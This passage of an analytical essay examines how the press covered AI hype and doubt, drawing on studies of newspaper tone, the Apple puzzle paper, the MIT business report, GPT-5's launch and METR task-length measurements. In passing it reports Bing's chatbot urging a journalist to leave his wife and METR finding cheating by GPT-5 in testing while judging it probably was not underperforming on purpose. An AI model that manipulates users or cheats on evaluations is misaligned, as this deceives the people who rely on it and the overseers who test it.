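| *The Washington Post* (48) | 50% | 29% |
| *The New York Times* (60) | 43% | 38% |
| *The Wall Street Journal* (100) | 27% | 58% |
| Cites only people with a stake in the AI product (52) | 21% | 71% |
| Cites people with a stake and others (115) | 32% | 46% |
| Cites nobody with a stake (41) | 71% | 12% |
| All articles (208) | 37% | 46% |

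Interested parties included companies, their staff, and university researchers describing tools they were building. Articles that cited only interested parties were about six times as likely to stress benefits as articles that cited none. The topic may have determined both the sources and the tone, since reporters call a product's makers when they cover a launch and critics when they cover a scandal. In the *Times*, 38 percent of the articles that cited only interested parties still stressed costs, usually because the journalist supplied the criticism. In the *Journal*, the figure was 7 percent.

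Grandiose language was rare. It usually took up a sentence or two and came from somebody in the industry. Disappointment was more common, and 53 percent of the 208 articles mentioned AI's shortcomings. In July 2021, the *Times* looked back at IBM's Watson, once promoted as a way to transform medicine, and called it a sobering example of hype. Only five articles mentioned mass unemployment, and a few mentioned a threat to humanity.

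Cautious coverage can still be inaccurate. On 29 June 2022, five months before ChatGPT came out, the *Journal* reported researchers' view that it was time to "reset expectations" about AI. The researchers had good reason to complain, because companies had exaggerated what their products could do. But some articles that year went further and predicted small, gradual steps, which soon proved wrong. Vicsek and colleagues point out a subtler problem, which is that 90 percent of the articles concentrated on the present, and readers who hear only about today's limitations may assume they will last. One year of coverage cannot establish a systematic bias towards doubt, but it does show that cautious reporting can leave people unprepared.

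### ChatGPT in the *New York Times*

Bareis (2026), in *Ask Me Anything ◕‿◕*, studied the websites of six chatbots (including old versions saved by the Internet Archive), statements by 17 prominent technology figures, and 86 *New York Times* articles from November 2022 to August 2024. To find the articles, he searched for terms such as "chatbot", which alone returned 723, and then selected by hand those about what chatbots could do. He coded the material interpretively, looking for metaphors, recurring motifs and theatrical effects, and did not count how often each one occurred.

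Bareis identifies four storylines. In the first, companies presented a program that predicts text as if it were a source of knowledge. On ChatGPT's early landing page, OpenAI invited people to "Ask me anything", although the chatbot could not look up information and often made things up. Another storyline focused on how uncanny chatbots could seem. In February 2023 the *Times* journalist Kevin Roose published a conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot tried to persuade him that he was unhappy in his marriage and should leave his wife.

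A third storyline presented competition between companies as a battle, with headlines such as "Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever". In the last, AI would bring either salvation or apocalypse. This storyline peaked in 2023, when technology leaders and AI researchers signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training the most powerful systems for at least six months. A second statement then ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bareis objects that these appeals distracted from duller questions, such as who owns the models and the data.

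The battle storyline has the best support because Bareis could compare the newspaper with its sources. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, told the *Times* that he sometimes worried when people used the word "race", and Bareis concludes that the newspaper promoted the idea of a race more than the chief executives did. For the other storylines, he shows that each theme appeared but not how often. The 86 articles could include a dozen about the apocalypse or only two, and sceptical articles on the same subjects could outnumber them.

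Bareis also defines hype as the emotional staging and circulation of a promise that is exaggerated and implausible, so he needs a separate way to tell which promises fit that description. In one of his examples, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said in May 2025 that she expected AI to approach human reasoning the following year, rather than around 2050 as people had previously thought. Bareis mentions that scientists and campaign groups criticised her for hyping AI. By October 2026 AI systems were producing new mathematics, so her forecast has held up much better than her critics expected. She may still have gone beyond the evidence available in May 2025, but showing that would require setting out the evidence as well as the criticism.

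### Inevitable technology and human-like machines

Two other studies covered more countries. In one, João Magalhães of the University of Manchester and Rik Smit of the University of Groningen analysed the language of AI coverage in the *New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* between June 2020 and September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's summary, *Less hype, more drama*, all three newspapers presented AI's impact as unavoidable but its direction as uncertain, which Magalhães and Smit call "open-ended technological inevitability". The newspapers portrayed governments, companies, experts and citizens as characters struggling over the outcome, and often compared AI with nuclear weapons and climate change.

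Magalhães said that the research "pushes back" against the common claim that journalists have systematically hyped AI. But he also criticised the journalists for serving the interests of big technology companies by making AI seem inevitable, and thought they should have given more space to people who called for radical resistance. In *Technological Hype and AI in Journalism*, Lewis, Zamith and Bunquin (2025) group the same study with research from China and Germany and conclude, by contrast, that journalists sustain hype through the signals they send in their work. Both descriptions fit the findings because they rest on different definitions of hype. Magalhães uses the word for cheering for AI, which the journalists mostly did not do, while Lewis and his co-authors use it for taking AI's importance for granted.

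A journalist in 2023 could reasonably call AI's impact unavoidable if that meant AI would affect schools and offices whatever any one country did. But the evidence did not support implying that nobody could decide how schools would use it.

Nguyen and Wischnewski (2026), in *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*, used a much larger sample than the study of the three American dailies, which Dennis Nguyen also co-authored. They collected 18,032 English-language articles published between 2022 and 2024 by 15 outlets, mostly in Europe, Asia and North America, to measure how often journalists describe large language models, the systems behind chatbots, as if they had minds. Software grouped the articles by topic and picked out 1,631 that were mainly about such models. It then found 2,188 sentences in which a model was the grammatical subject. The researchers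 coded these by hand, separating sentences that describe a model as doing something, as in "ChatGPT wrote an essay", from those that describe it as thinking or knowing something.

About 45 percent of the articles on language models described them as agents in the first sense. Only 144 articles, or 8.8 percent, described them in terms of human-like thought, and none attributed feelings to them. Nguyen and Wischnewski found that the practice varied by outlet but not by region, and that the *New York Times*, Singapore's *Straits Times* and the news agency AFP were above average. Journalists did not always mean it as praise, since calling a chatbot a "bullshitter" also attributes a kind of mind to it. Only about 6 percent of the sentences explicitly denied that a model could think or act.

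How reassuring the result sounds depends on the denominator. The same 144 articles make up 0.8 percent of the whole sample, 8.8 percent of the articles on language models and 19 percent of those that described a model as an agent. The method also misses articles that call a chatbot "it" throughout but still give readers an inflated idea of its abilities, for example by describing its successes and leaving out its failures. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) argues that human-like language helps produce the false impressions that hype depends on, but only experiments on readers can show how large that effect is.

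### Outlet, date and definition

The results differ most clearly by newspaper. In the same year, the same coders found that 58 percent of the *Journal*'s articles stressed benefits, compared with 29 percent of the *Post*'s. The *Journal* also published almost half of the 208 articles, which raises the overall share stressing benefits. Benefits lead costs by 46 percent to 37 across all the articles, but by only about 42 to 40 if each newspaper counts equally. Without the *Journal*, costs lead by 46 to 34, so a study of only the *Times* and the *Post* would have found the press rather negative about AI.

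Vicsek and colleagues found little hype and Bareis found a lot, but different outlets can't explain this because both studied the *New York Times*. Their samples do, however, cover different months. The number of AI articles in the three American dailies peaked in 2019, fell, and then rose sharply in 2023, so one team studied a quiet period and the other a boom. How the tone changed is less clear. Some studies of coverage after ChatGPT found more emphasis on risks than before, while another found that positive coverage still dominated, and many looked only at headlines or parts of articles because there was so much to read. In *Framing Generative AI*, Lee and Park (2026) found that social and economic effects were the most common subjects of later coverage in the *Times* and the *Journal*, but this doesn't show how the tone changed. A better test would apply the 40-point coding sheet to the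 same three newspapers in 2023.

The definitions of hype differ even more than the dates. Vicsek and her co-authors count coverage as hype only if its language is enthusiastic or grandiose and its volume rises. A quiet year cannot fully meet the second condition, however enthusiastic its articles are. Their definition also excludes exaggerated warnings, which some researchers call "doomsday hype" and which overlap with criti-hype, whereas Bareis includes them. A news story about the 2023 statement on extinction would therefore count as coverage of AI's harms in one study and as hype in the other. The disagreement also affects how to classify coverage of the September 2026 extinction warnings.

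*Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* quotes a definition of hype that is closer to everyday usage: "the misrepresentation and overinflation of AI capabilities and performance". To apply it, a researcher would have to compare each article with what the system could do at the time. None of the studies above did this systematically. They measured subjects, sources, tone and vocabulary, and whether these are balanced doesn't determine whether an article is accurate.

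The evidence supports the claims that companies supplied much of the news, that articles quoting only interested parties were much more positive, and that at least one leading newspaper made the competition between companies more dramatic than the companies did. It does not support the broader claim that newspapers in general exaggerated AI.

### The hype cycle

People often explain changes in AI coverage with the hype cycle, a curve that the consulting firm Gartner introduced in 1995. It plots expectations against time in five stages. An early demonstration attracts attention, and a few successes raise expectations to an unjustified peak. Products then disappoint, and interest falls into a "trough of disillusionment". People who persist gradually learn what the technology is good for, and expectations level off close to what it can do.

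Scholars developed a related but more careful idea in the sociology of expectations, which studies how promises about a technology affect what people do before anyone knows whether the promises are true. Suppose a company predicts that its next model will write reliable software. Investors who believe it pay for more chips, students choose courses to match, and a government that fears falling behind relaxes its rules. These responses make the prediction more likely to come true and take money away from alternatives. A forecast that went beyond the evidence can therefore turn out right partly because people believed it. Likewise, investors who expect a technology to fail can make failure more likely by withholding money.

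This theory allows for patterns other than a single peak followed by a single trough. In *Comparing technological hype cycles* (2013), Harro van Lente, Charlotte Spitters and Alexander Peine found that the patterns for internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors varied a great deal. Vicsek and colleagues cite other research in which several cycles followed one another, competing stories existed at the same time, or excited language and media attention rose and fell separately. The Economist, in *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024), traced breakthrough technologies over time and estimated that perhaps a fifth go through the whole sequence from excitement to despair to wide use. It also estimated that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never recover. Critics such as the sociologist Arie Rip have called Gartner's curve a "folk theory", meaning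 that practitioners believe it without much evidence.

AI fits the hype cycle badly. By 2021 and 2022, the number of articles had fallen from its 2019 peak and their tone was disappointed, so a follower of the hype cycle would have concluded that AI had entered its trough. A few scholars suggested at the time that an "AI winter", a period of low funding and interest, might be starting. The curve predicts slow improvement after the trough, but coverage rose far above the 2019 peak within about a year. Because the curve has no fixed timescale, its defenders can adjust it to fit almost any history. They could say, for example, that ChatGPT was a new technology with its own cycle, or that 2019 was only a bump on the way up. Readers therefore can't use the curve to predict what will happen next.

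The curve can also bias how people receive announcements. Someone who is sure that every boom ends in a trough can dismiss the next capability announcement without examining it, and can take any disappointing product as confirmation. An investor who believes in the final plateau can dismiss a real failure just as easily. Both would do better to examine the evidence each announcement provides.

### Exaggeration in press releases

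The clearest measurement of where overstatement enters the news comes from medicine. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Petroc Sumner and colleagues (2014) collected 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011. They compared each release with the scientific paper it announced and the news stories that followed, 668 in all. Using the paper as the benchmark, they could tell whether a claim was first exaggerated in the press release or in the news.

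They looked for three kinds of exaggeration in releases and stories: giving readers more direct advice than the paper did, presenting a correlation as a cause, and applying the results of animal research to people.

| Exaggeration | Press releases that contained it | News stories that contained it, if the release did | News stories that contained it, if the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
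| Cause from correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animals to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Most of the exaggeration in the news stories was already in the university press releases, which scientists usually help to write or approve. If every release had led to the same number of stories, an exaggerated release would have preceded about 70 percent of the stories with exaggerated advice or causal claims, and 83 percent of those that wrongly applied animal research to people. Journalists added their own exaggerations to between 10 and 18 percent of the stories that followed a release without exaggeration. Exaggerated releases did not clearly get more coverage, so the universities seem to have gained little from exaggerating.

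Because the study was observational, it cannot prove that the releases caused the errors. Some findings may tempt press officers and journalists to exaggerate independently. A later randomised trial by several of the same researchers supports the original result, though less strongly. They asked press offices to tone down selected headlines and claims to match the evidence. News headlines became slightly more accurate, and the effect was small because many press offices did not fully follow the instructions. The toned-down releases received no less coverage.

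Newspapers that rely on company announcements probably make the same kind of mistake about AI, but the figures for health news do not apply to AI coverage. Health reporters can usually read the peer-reviewed paper behind a release. An AI company often writes both the announcement and the technical report, and sometimes publishes only the announcement, which leaves reporters no independent document to check for overstatement. Companies can also make innocent errors. Anthropic's report on the 2025 hacking campaign gave the wrong attack speed, which a journalist could have copied in good faith.

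Research on AI coverage can itself be misreported. Brennen and his co-authors found that 33 percent of the sources in British coverage came from industry, but the Oxford Internet Institute's press release reported this as 33 percent of the *articles*. An article can quote several people, so the true share of articles with an industry source could well be higher. The press release therefore gave journalists a wrong figure, though not necessarily an exaggerated one.

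### Hype as a source of power

*Deconstructing AI Hype* (Chowdhary, Zhang and Green, 2026) argues that hype is a problem because it helps to entrench AI, not because it describes AI inaccurately. Entrenchment here means that power and resources concentrate in the AI industry, AI spreads quickly through other sectors, and the public has little say. Most critics recommend literacy, or teaching people how AI works so that they can recognise false claims. The paper instead recommends "contestation", which means undermining the legitimacy of those who spread hype and organising to pursue other paths for AI.

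The argument has strengths. A company can gain power from a true announcement as easily as from a false one, and a true claim that its software can do the work of a call centre may lead to more job losses than a false one would. Blix and Glimmer had earlier raised a similar worry, in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, about critics who dismiss AI as a con or a bubble. Anyone who believes that the technology does not work has little reason to prepare for what happens if it does. The sociology of expectations also supports the claim that promises influence investment and policy long before anyone can check them.

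Publicity can win a product its first month of attention, but how much power the company has several years later also depends on whether the product does what the company said it would. This helps explain why some hype brings lasting power and some does not. IBM promoted Watson for years, but by 2021 the *New York Times* reported that the grand visions were gone. Meta's chatbot BlenderBot flopped after its release in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT. Bareis attributes its failure to wrong answers but adds that ChatGPT had the same weakness, so errors alone do not explain why only BlenderBot failed. People kept using ChatGPT after the first excitement, most likely because many of them found it useful.

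Inaccurate claims can also do harm without entrenching the companies that make them. A patient who trusts a chatbot's medical advice because an advertisement called it reliable may suffer even if the company goes bankrupt the next day. An account of industry hype also does little to explain excessive doubt, such as the disappointed coverage of mid-2022. That coverage did not obviously serve the AI companies, but it still misled some readers about what was coming.

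The remedy is a bigger problem. Bareis similarly recommends that people ignore those who spread hype and that critics attack their standing to speak, because even a well-reasoned rebuttal brings them attention. This may work as a political tactic, but people who form their beliefs this way treat everything a speaker announces alike. The companies that make AI are often the first to find a dangerous flaw in it, and people who have learned to disregard them will also disregard their accurate warnings. Source discounting at least allows people to give weight to outside confirmation and to admissions that a company had no reason to invent.

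People can also care about both power and accuracy. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) argues that technology companies benefit from public panic about AI, because confusion and fear divert attention from present harms and strengthen the companies' influence over regulation. It nevertheless proposes better technical literacy, along with regulation, accountability for institutions and more democratic input. People who want to contest a company's plans need to know which of its claims are true, at least so that they don't overlook a product that already works while organising against one that never will.

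## Summer 2025: three announcements read as proof that AI had stalled

People can accept bad news about AI as uncritically as good news. In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported that leading AI models broke down on puzzles. In August, a report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) became famous for finding that 95 percent of company AI pilots brought no return, and OpenAI released its new model GPT-5 to widespread complaints. Many commentators concluded that AI had stalled, which believers in the hype cycle already expected. Each announcement contained a narrower claim that was at least partly right, but the models kept improving, faster than before.

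### Apple's four puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models, language models trained to write out their working at length before they answer. Standard mathematics tests may overstate these models' ability, because the answers can appear in their training data, so the Apple team used four puzzles that it could make harder step by step. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involved jumping checkers and rearranging blocks.

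The models could not run code and had to write out every move, which a program then checked. On the easiest puzzles, ordinary language models did at least as well as the reasoning models. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, but both kinds scored almost zero on large ones. As the puzzles neared the size at which the reasoning models failed, those models wrote out less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving the models the procedure for solving the puzzle did not improve their performance. The researchers concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning", but acknowledged that puzzles test only a narrow part of reasoning.

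### How long is a correct answer?

The first dispute was about the length of the solution. To move a tower of n disks, a player must move the n − 1 smaller disks out of the way, move the largest disk, and then move the smaller ones back on top. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n disks need at least 2^n − 1 moves.

Models write in tokens, which are short pieces of text, and can produce only a limited number in one answer. The Apple team allowed up to 64,000. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, estimated that each move takes about ten tokens.

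| Disks | Moves needed | Tokens needed to list them |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 70 |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

With 15 disks, a perfect answer is five times longer than the limit, so a model would score zero however well it reasoned. But the models had already failed at eight disks, where the answer easily fits. In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus defended the Apple team mainly on this point. The limit would matter at about seven disks if models copied out the whole list of moves again at every step. Lawsen first assumed that they did, then corrected himself after readers pointed out that they don't. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the Hanoi test with some of the same models and found no cut-off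 answers.

Another explanation is that small errors add up. A model that gets each move right 99.9 percent of the time would complete 255 moves without an error about 77 percent of the time, but 1,023 moves only 36 percent of the time. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested a variant of the puzzle with shuffled disk labels and found that accumulated small errors fitted the collapse well, without any failure of reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues had replied to a similar objection by making one model, DeepSeek-R1, always choose its most likely next token, which removes the randomness from its choices. It still collapsed at eight disks, but a model's most likely token can still be wrong.

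However, a constant error rate per move does not explain the whole pattern. Eight disks take about twice as many moves as seven, so the success rate at eight should be roughly the square of the rate at seven. As Marcus pointed out in *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved a little under 80 percent of the seven-disk puzzles but almost none of the eight-disk ones. With a constant error rate, it should have solved more than half of the eight-disk puzzles.

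The models may have stopped trying to work through every move. Lawsen quotes one that wrote it would stop "to avoid making this too long". According to The Decoder, Lawrence Chan, a researcher at the testing organisation METR, thought this showed good judgement, since writing out thousands of moves by hand is a bad way to solve the puzzle. The Apple team counted it as a failure because the models had been told to write the moves and had enough space. Both descriptions can be true. A model that abandons a tedious task is unreliable at that task, but stopping is poor evidence that it cannot understand the puzzle.

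### The puzzles that had no solution

River Crossing had a more embarrassing problem, because some of its puzzles were impossible to solve. According to the retest in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a boat for k people can take everyone across only if k is at least four or there are no more than 2k − 1 pairs. A boat for three can therefore get at most five pairs across. The Apple paper gives a capacity of three for all the larger puzzles, so models lost marks for not solving those with six or more pairs.

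In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They argued that their main finding still held because the models had mostly failed River Crossing at three pairs, which needs only 11 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically made about four correct moves. These failures support the Apple team's finding more strongly than the Hanoi results do, because neither output limits nor errors accumulating over thousands of moves can explain failure on such a short puzzle.

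The critics' best argument was about code. Lawsen asked several models to write a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, and they did so with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials. The Apple team compared letting models write code to letting students use software in a mathematics exam meant to test their understanding. Chan replied that ordinary chatbots come with tools for running code, so there is little reason to judge the model without them. Banning code makes sense for studying what a model can do unaided, but someone who wants to know whether AI can do their job needs to know how the model performs with its tools.

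Enthusiasts were no more careful than sceptics. Lawsen wrote his reply with the AI model Claude Opus and intended it as "obvious satire", as he explained in a passage quoted in Kellogg's *Bluesky Thread* (2025). It contained mathematical errors, yet many people shared it as a serious refutation. VentureBeat reported that asking for code "eliminated the collapse entirely", a far stronger claim than a handful of trials could support. In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus mocked the people who had reposted the reply. But the reply was correct about the unsolvable puzzles and about output limits above 12 disks, and readers who dismissed those points because of their source made the opposite mistake.

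### Ninety-five percent of what?

The MIT report came from NANDA, a project at the MIT Media Lab that develops infrastructure for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks for users). MIT NANDA's *The GenAI Divide* (2025) states in its summary that, despite $30–40 billion of investment, "95% of organizations are getting zero return" on generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025) quotes a sentence with a different claim, that 5 percent of "integrated AI pilots" were extracting millions in value while most had no measurable effect on profit and loss. Estrada (2025), whose Fortune article helped spread the figure, wrote that about 5 percent of pilots achieved rapid revenue growth.

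These statements make different claims. One company can run several pilots, and a pilot can be worthwhile without earning millions or quickly raising revenue. A tool that saves each employee an hour a week might have no visible effect on the accounts after six months.

According to the summary, the 5 percent is the share of organisations that had put an AI system built for business use into production. Sixty percent had evaluated such systems, and 20 percent had reached the pilot stage. If these percentages refer to the same organisations, a quarter of those that ran a pilot succeeded, and most of the other 95 percent had never run one. "95 percent of pilots fail" was therefore a poor summary of the report's numbers. By comparison, about 40 percent of organisations reported that they had deployed general chatbots.

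The sample was also small. According to PPC Land, the researchers reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed representatives of 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences. Five percent of 52 organisations is two or three. Even in a random sample, three successes out of 52 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 to 16 percent. Conference attendees are not a random sample of business leaders, and the researchers relied largely on what people told them rather than on company accounts.

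The same report found that workers at more than 90 percent of the companies used personal chatbot accounts for their jobs, often without permission, while only 40 percent of the companies had official subscriptions, as Fortune (2025) reported the day after Estrada's article. Any time these workers saved would not count toward the return on an official pilot. NANDA's researchers blamed the failures mostly on tools that did not remember feedback or adapt to how a company worked. They did not conclude that AI had stopped improving. NANDA builds infrastructure for agents, so it had some interest in finding that existing tools were inadequate.

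A blog post with the same title as the MIT report's subtitle, *State of AI in Business 2025* (2025), connected the 95 percent figure with headlines about an "AI bubble" and with investors who were betting against AI shares. On 19 August, a day after Estrada's article appeared, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell by about 3.5 percent and shares in the software company Palantir by about 9 percent. Market commentators named the report as one cause, along with a recent remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that investors were overexcited about AI. Nobody can tell from one day's prices how much the report contributed. The fall was also weak evidence for the 95 percent figure, since some sellers may have known only the headline.

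### GPT-5 and its buildup

OpenAI itself had raised expectations for GPT-5. At the launch on 7 August 2025, Altman compared GPT-3 to a high school student and GPT-4 to a college student, and called GPT-5 "a legitimate Ph.D-level expert in anything" (Smith, 2025). The night before, he had posted a picture of the Death Star, the planet-destroying weapon from *Star Wars*. According to The Verge's *GPT-5 failed the hype test*, he had also compared the model to the first iPhone with a high-resolution screen, after which he never wanted to go back to a lower-resolution one.

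Users soon posted examples of GPT-5 making simple mistakes in mathematics and geography, and many wanted the older model GPT-4o back. GPT-5 used software to choose whether a fast model or a slower reasoning model answered each question. Part of the problem was that this software broke for part of a day. Altman said GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" as a result, according to Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025). He restored access to older models and promised more use of the reasoning models. But the developer Simon Willison, who had tried GPT-5 early, called it his new favourite, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s GPT-5 Met With Mixed Reviews, Confusion in First Day* (2025).

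Some critics drew broad conclusions about AI progress from GPT-5's poor launch. Axios quotes Marcus as writing that "nobody with intellectual integrity" could still believe that "pure scaling", meaning more data and computing power, would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Bloomberg's opinion article *OpenAI’s ChatGPT-5 Rollout Disaster Ruined My Faith in AGI* treated the launch as evidence of a plateau and raised the possibility of securities fraud. The Week's *GPT-5* noted that investors in other AI companies were largely unconcerned.

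Test results were mixed but did not show a plateau. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* reports that GPT-5 scored 65.7 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 9.9 percent on ARC-AGI-2, two sets of visual puzzles, behind xAI's Grok 4 at 66.7 and 16 percent. METR found that GPT-5 could complete software tasks that take a skilled person about two hours and 17 minutes, succeeding half the time, compared with about an hour for the best model it had reported in March. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) adds that an automated AI review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating but helped to establish that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose.

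The disappointment depended partly on which earlier model people compared GPT-5 with. The improvement over GPT-4 was enormous. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and, by METR's measure, could handle tasks that take people about five minutes. But OpenAI had released several models in between, including the reasoning model o3 in April 2025, and people who had used o3 saw only a modest gain. Those who had used only the free version of ChatGPT may have missed the improvement because ChatGPT often sent their questions to the fast model. Doubts about OpenAI's claims for GPT-5 were often justified, as the withdrawn claim about Erdős problems in October 2025 would show. GPT-5 fell short of Altman's description, but it was still better than the models before it.

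### What happened to the models

None of the three announcements measured whether AI was improving, which requires testing the same ability at different times. The Apple team tested models at a single point in time, the MIT researchers studied how businesses used AI, and critics compared GPT-5 with what people had hoped for.

METR timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then gave the tasks to AI models (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*). Models succeed less often as tasks get longer, and a model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour, and it had been doubling roughly every seven months. The model with that horizon was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could hardly ever solve the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks. Its failure at the puzzle was therefore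 a poor guide to whether it could do useful work.

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a horizon of four hours and 50 minutes, a figure discussed in AXRP's *47* (2026). In a November 2026 report on how well models can do AI research, METR gave horizons of up to 27 hours. If the seven-month doubling had continued from March 2025, the figure would have been about seven hours. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* had calculated that the horizon was growing tenfold a year, and expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027. In November METR still found a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which is also tenfold a year.

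The 27 hours come from new, harder tasks with answers that METR can check, so they are not strictly comparable with the hour of March 2025. Both figures are for tasks that a model fails half the time, and many jobs involve work that nobody can score as neatly. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* warns against reading the results as a forecast that AI will soon replace most office workers. Enthusiastic coverage also contains errors. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) said that AI was getting "twice as good" every seven months, but completing tasks twice as long does not make a model twice as good.

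Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no scale of AI ability has equal steps the way a temperature scale does, so claims that AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall" both lack a sound measure. This is a good reason to doubt statements about exactly how fast AI is improving. It is a weaker defense of the claim that progress stopped in 2025, since disputing that claim requires showing only that later models could do more than earlier ones, not how much more.

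The Apple team's narrow finding, that models have trouble carrying out long exact procedures unaided, held up better. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) gave two leading models long chains of logical operations. On the longest chains, the models were right about 1 percent of the time without tools. With code, one of them scored 88 percent, even with its unfinished answers counted as failures. Code is an easy remedy, and there are others. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system built from language models that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake.

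The broad conclusion that AI had stalled was wrong, but the narrow claims about business and GPT-5 also had some truth. Many companies had probably not earned a visible return on AI by mid-2025, though the MIT report could not establish that the share was 95 percent. GPT-5 was not an expert in everything.

### Who said that AI had stalled, and why people believed it

Some of the exaggeration began with the researchers, as it often does in health news. Shojaee and colleagues showed that models fail at long exact procedures and at some short puzzles, but their title called the models' thinking an illusion. Willison wrote on his blog that he thought the paper received far more attention than it deserved because its title appealed to people who already considered language models overhyped junk.

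Others took the claim further. VentureBeat reported that Ruben Hassid, the creator of an AI tool for writing LinkedIn posts, had announced that Apple had "just proved" that reasoning models "don't actually reason at all". MacRumors' *Apple Research Questions AI Reasoning Models Just Days Before WWDC* (2025) suggested much the same. Molloy's Australian news story *‘Complete collapse’* (2025) called the paper a "bombshell report" and told readers in the headline that "your job is probably safe – for now", although the Apple team had not tested the models on any job.

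Marcus probably did the most to spread the broad conclusion. More than 150,000 people read his first post about the paper, and the Guardian published a version of it, *When billion-dollar AIs break down over puzzles a child can do*. He had argued since 1998 that neural networks, the technology behind language models, fail on problems unlike those in their training data, and the Apple results supported that view. His long-held position is a reason to discount his enthusiasm for the results, but not his argument about eight disks, which anyone could check. His claims were also more careful than some of the headlines. He admitted that many people fail at eight disks too, and expected language models to remain useful for coding and writing for at least a decade. But he wrote that the chances of models like Claude or o3 reaching AGI seemed "truly remote", which a test on four puzzles could not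 establish.

Apple's name added to the paper's effect. According to VentureBeat, many readers took the paper as an admission from inside the technology industry, but Apple was behind its rivals in language models and had little to lose by making one. Some critics instead suspected Apple of belittling a technology it had failed to master. The puzzles were public and other researchers could repeat the tests, so neither guess about Apple's motives was much use in judging the paper.

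The broad conclusion also suited people with different interests. Workers who feared for their jobs could take comfort from it, investors who had bet against AI shares could profit if others believed it, and people tired of AI advertising could see the advertisers humiliated. The conclusion was also easy to remember and repeat, since most people can picture a child's puzzle and can quote "95 percent" without reading a business report. Because the three disappointments came within eleven weeks, they looked like independent confirmation of one another, although they concerned different things.

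Readers who saw only the headlines had little reason to doubt them. Commentators who followed AI closely had less excuse, because METR had published its seven-month trend in March 2025 and GPT-5's result was above that trend when the model came out. One summer is too short to show a systematic bias, but Marcus had already published an essay titled "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in 2022, before ChatGPT. His claim that scaling alone will not produce AGI remains open, because the later gains also came from training models to reason and giving them tools. He counts the use of code as a vindication, since he has long wanted AI to combine neural networks with conventional programs. That position is compatible with rapid progress, so it was a poor basis for telling people that progress had ended.

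## GPT-2 and Claude Mythos: models described as too dangerous to release

AI companies sometimes announce that a model is so capable that releasing it would be dangerous. Such a warning is also a claim about the model's capabilities, so anyone who distrusts a company's advertising has a reason to distrust the warning too. OpenAI held back the language model GPT-2 in 2019, and many people came to remember the decision as a false alarm. When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, critics cited GPT-2 as a reason to doubt the new warning.

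### OpenAI holds back GPT-2

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019) introduced GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any text a user gave it. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and had learned to predict the next word by training on the text of 8 million web pages. OpenAI published a paper and a version less than a tenth as large, but withheld the full model, the training code and the data. It feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online and mass-produce abuse and spam.

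OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 was more modest than its later reputation, and it did not contain the phrase "too dangerous to release". OpenAI said that the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water and produced reasonable text only about half the time, even on familiar topics. The company called its release decision an experiment, wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today", and expected that some other researchers could reproduce the model.

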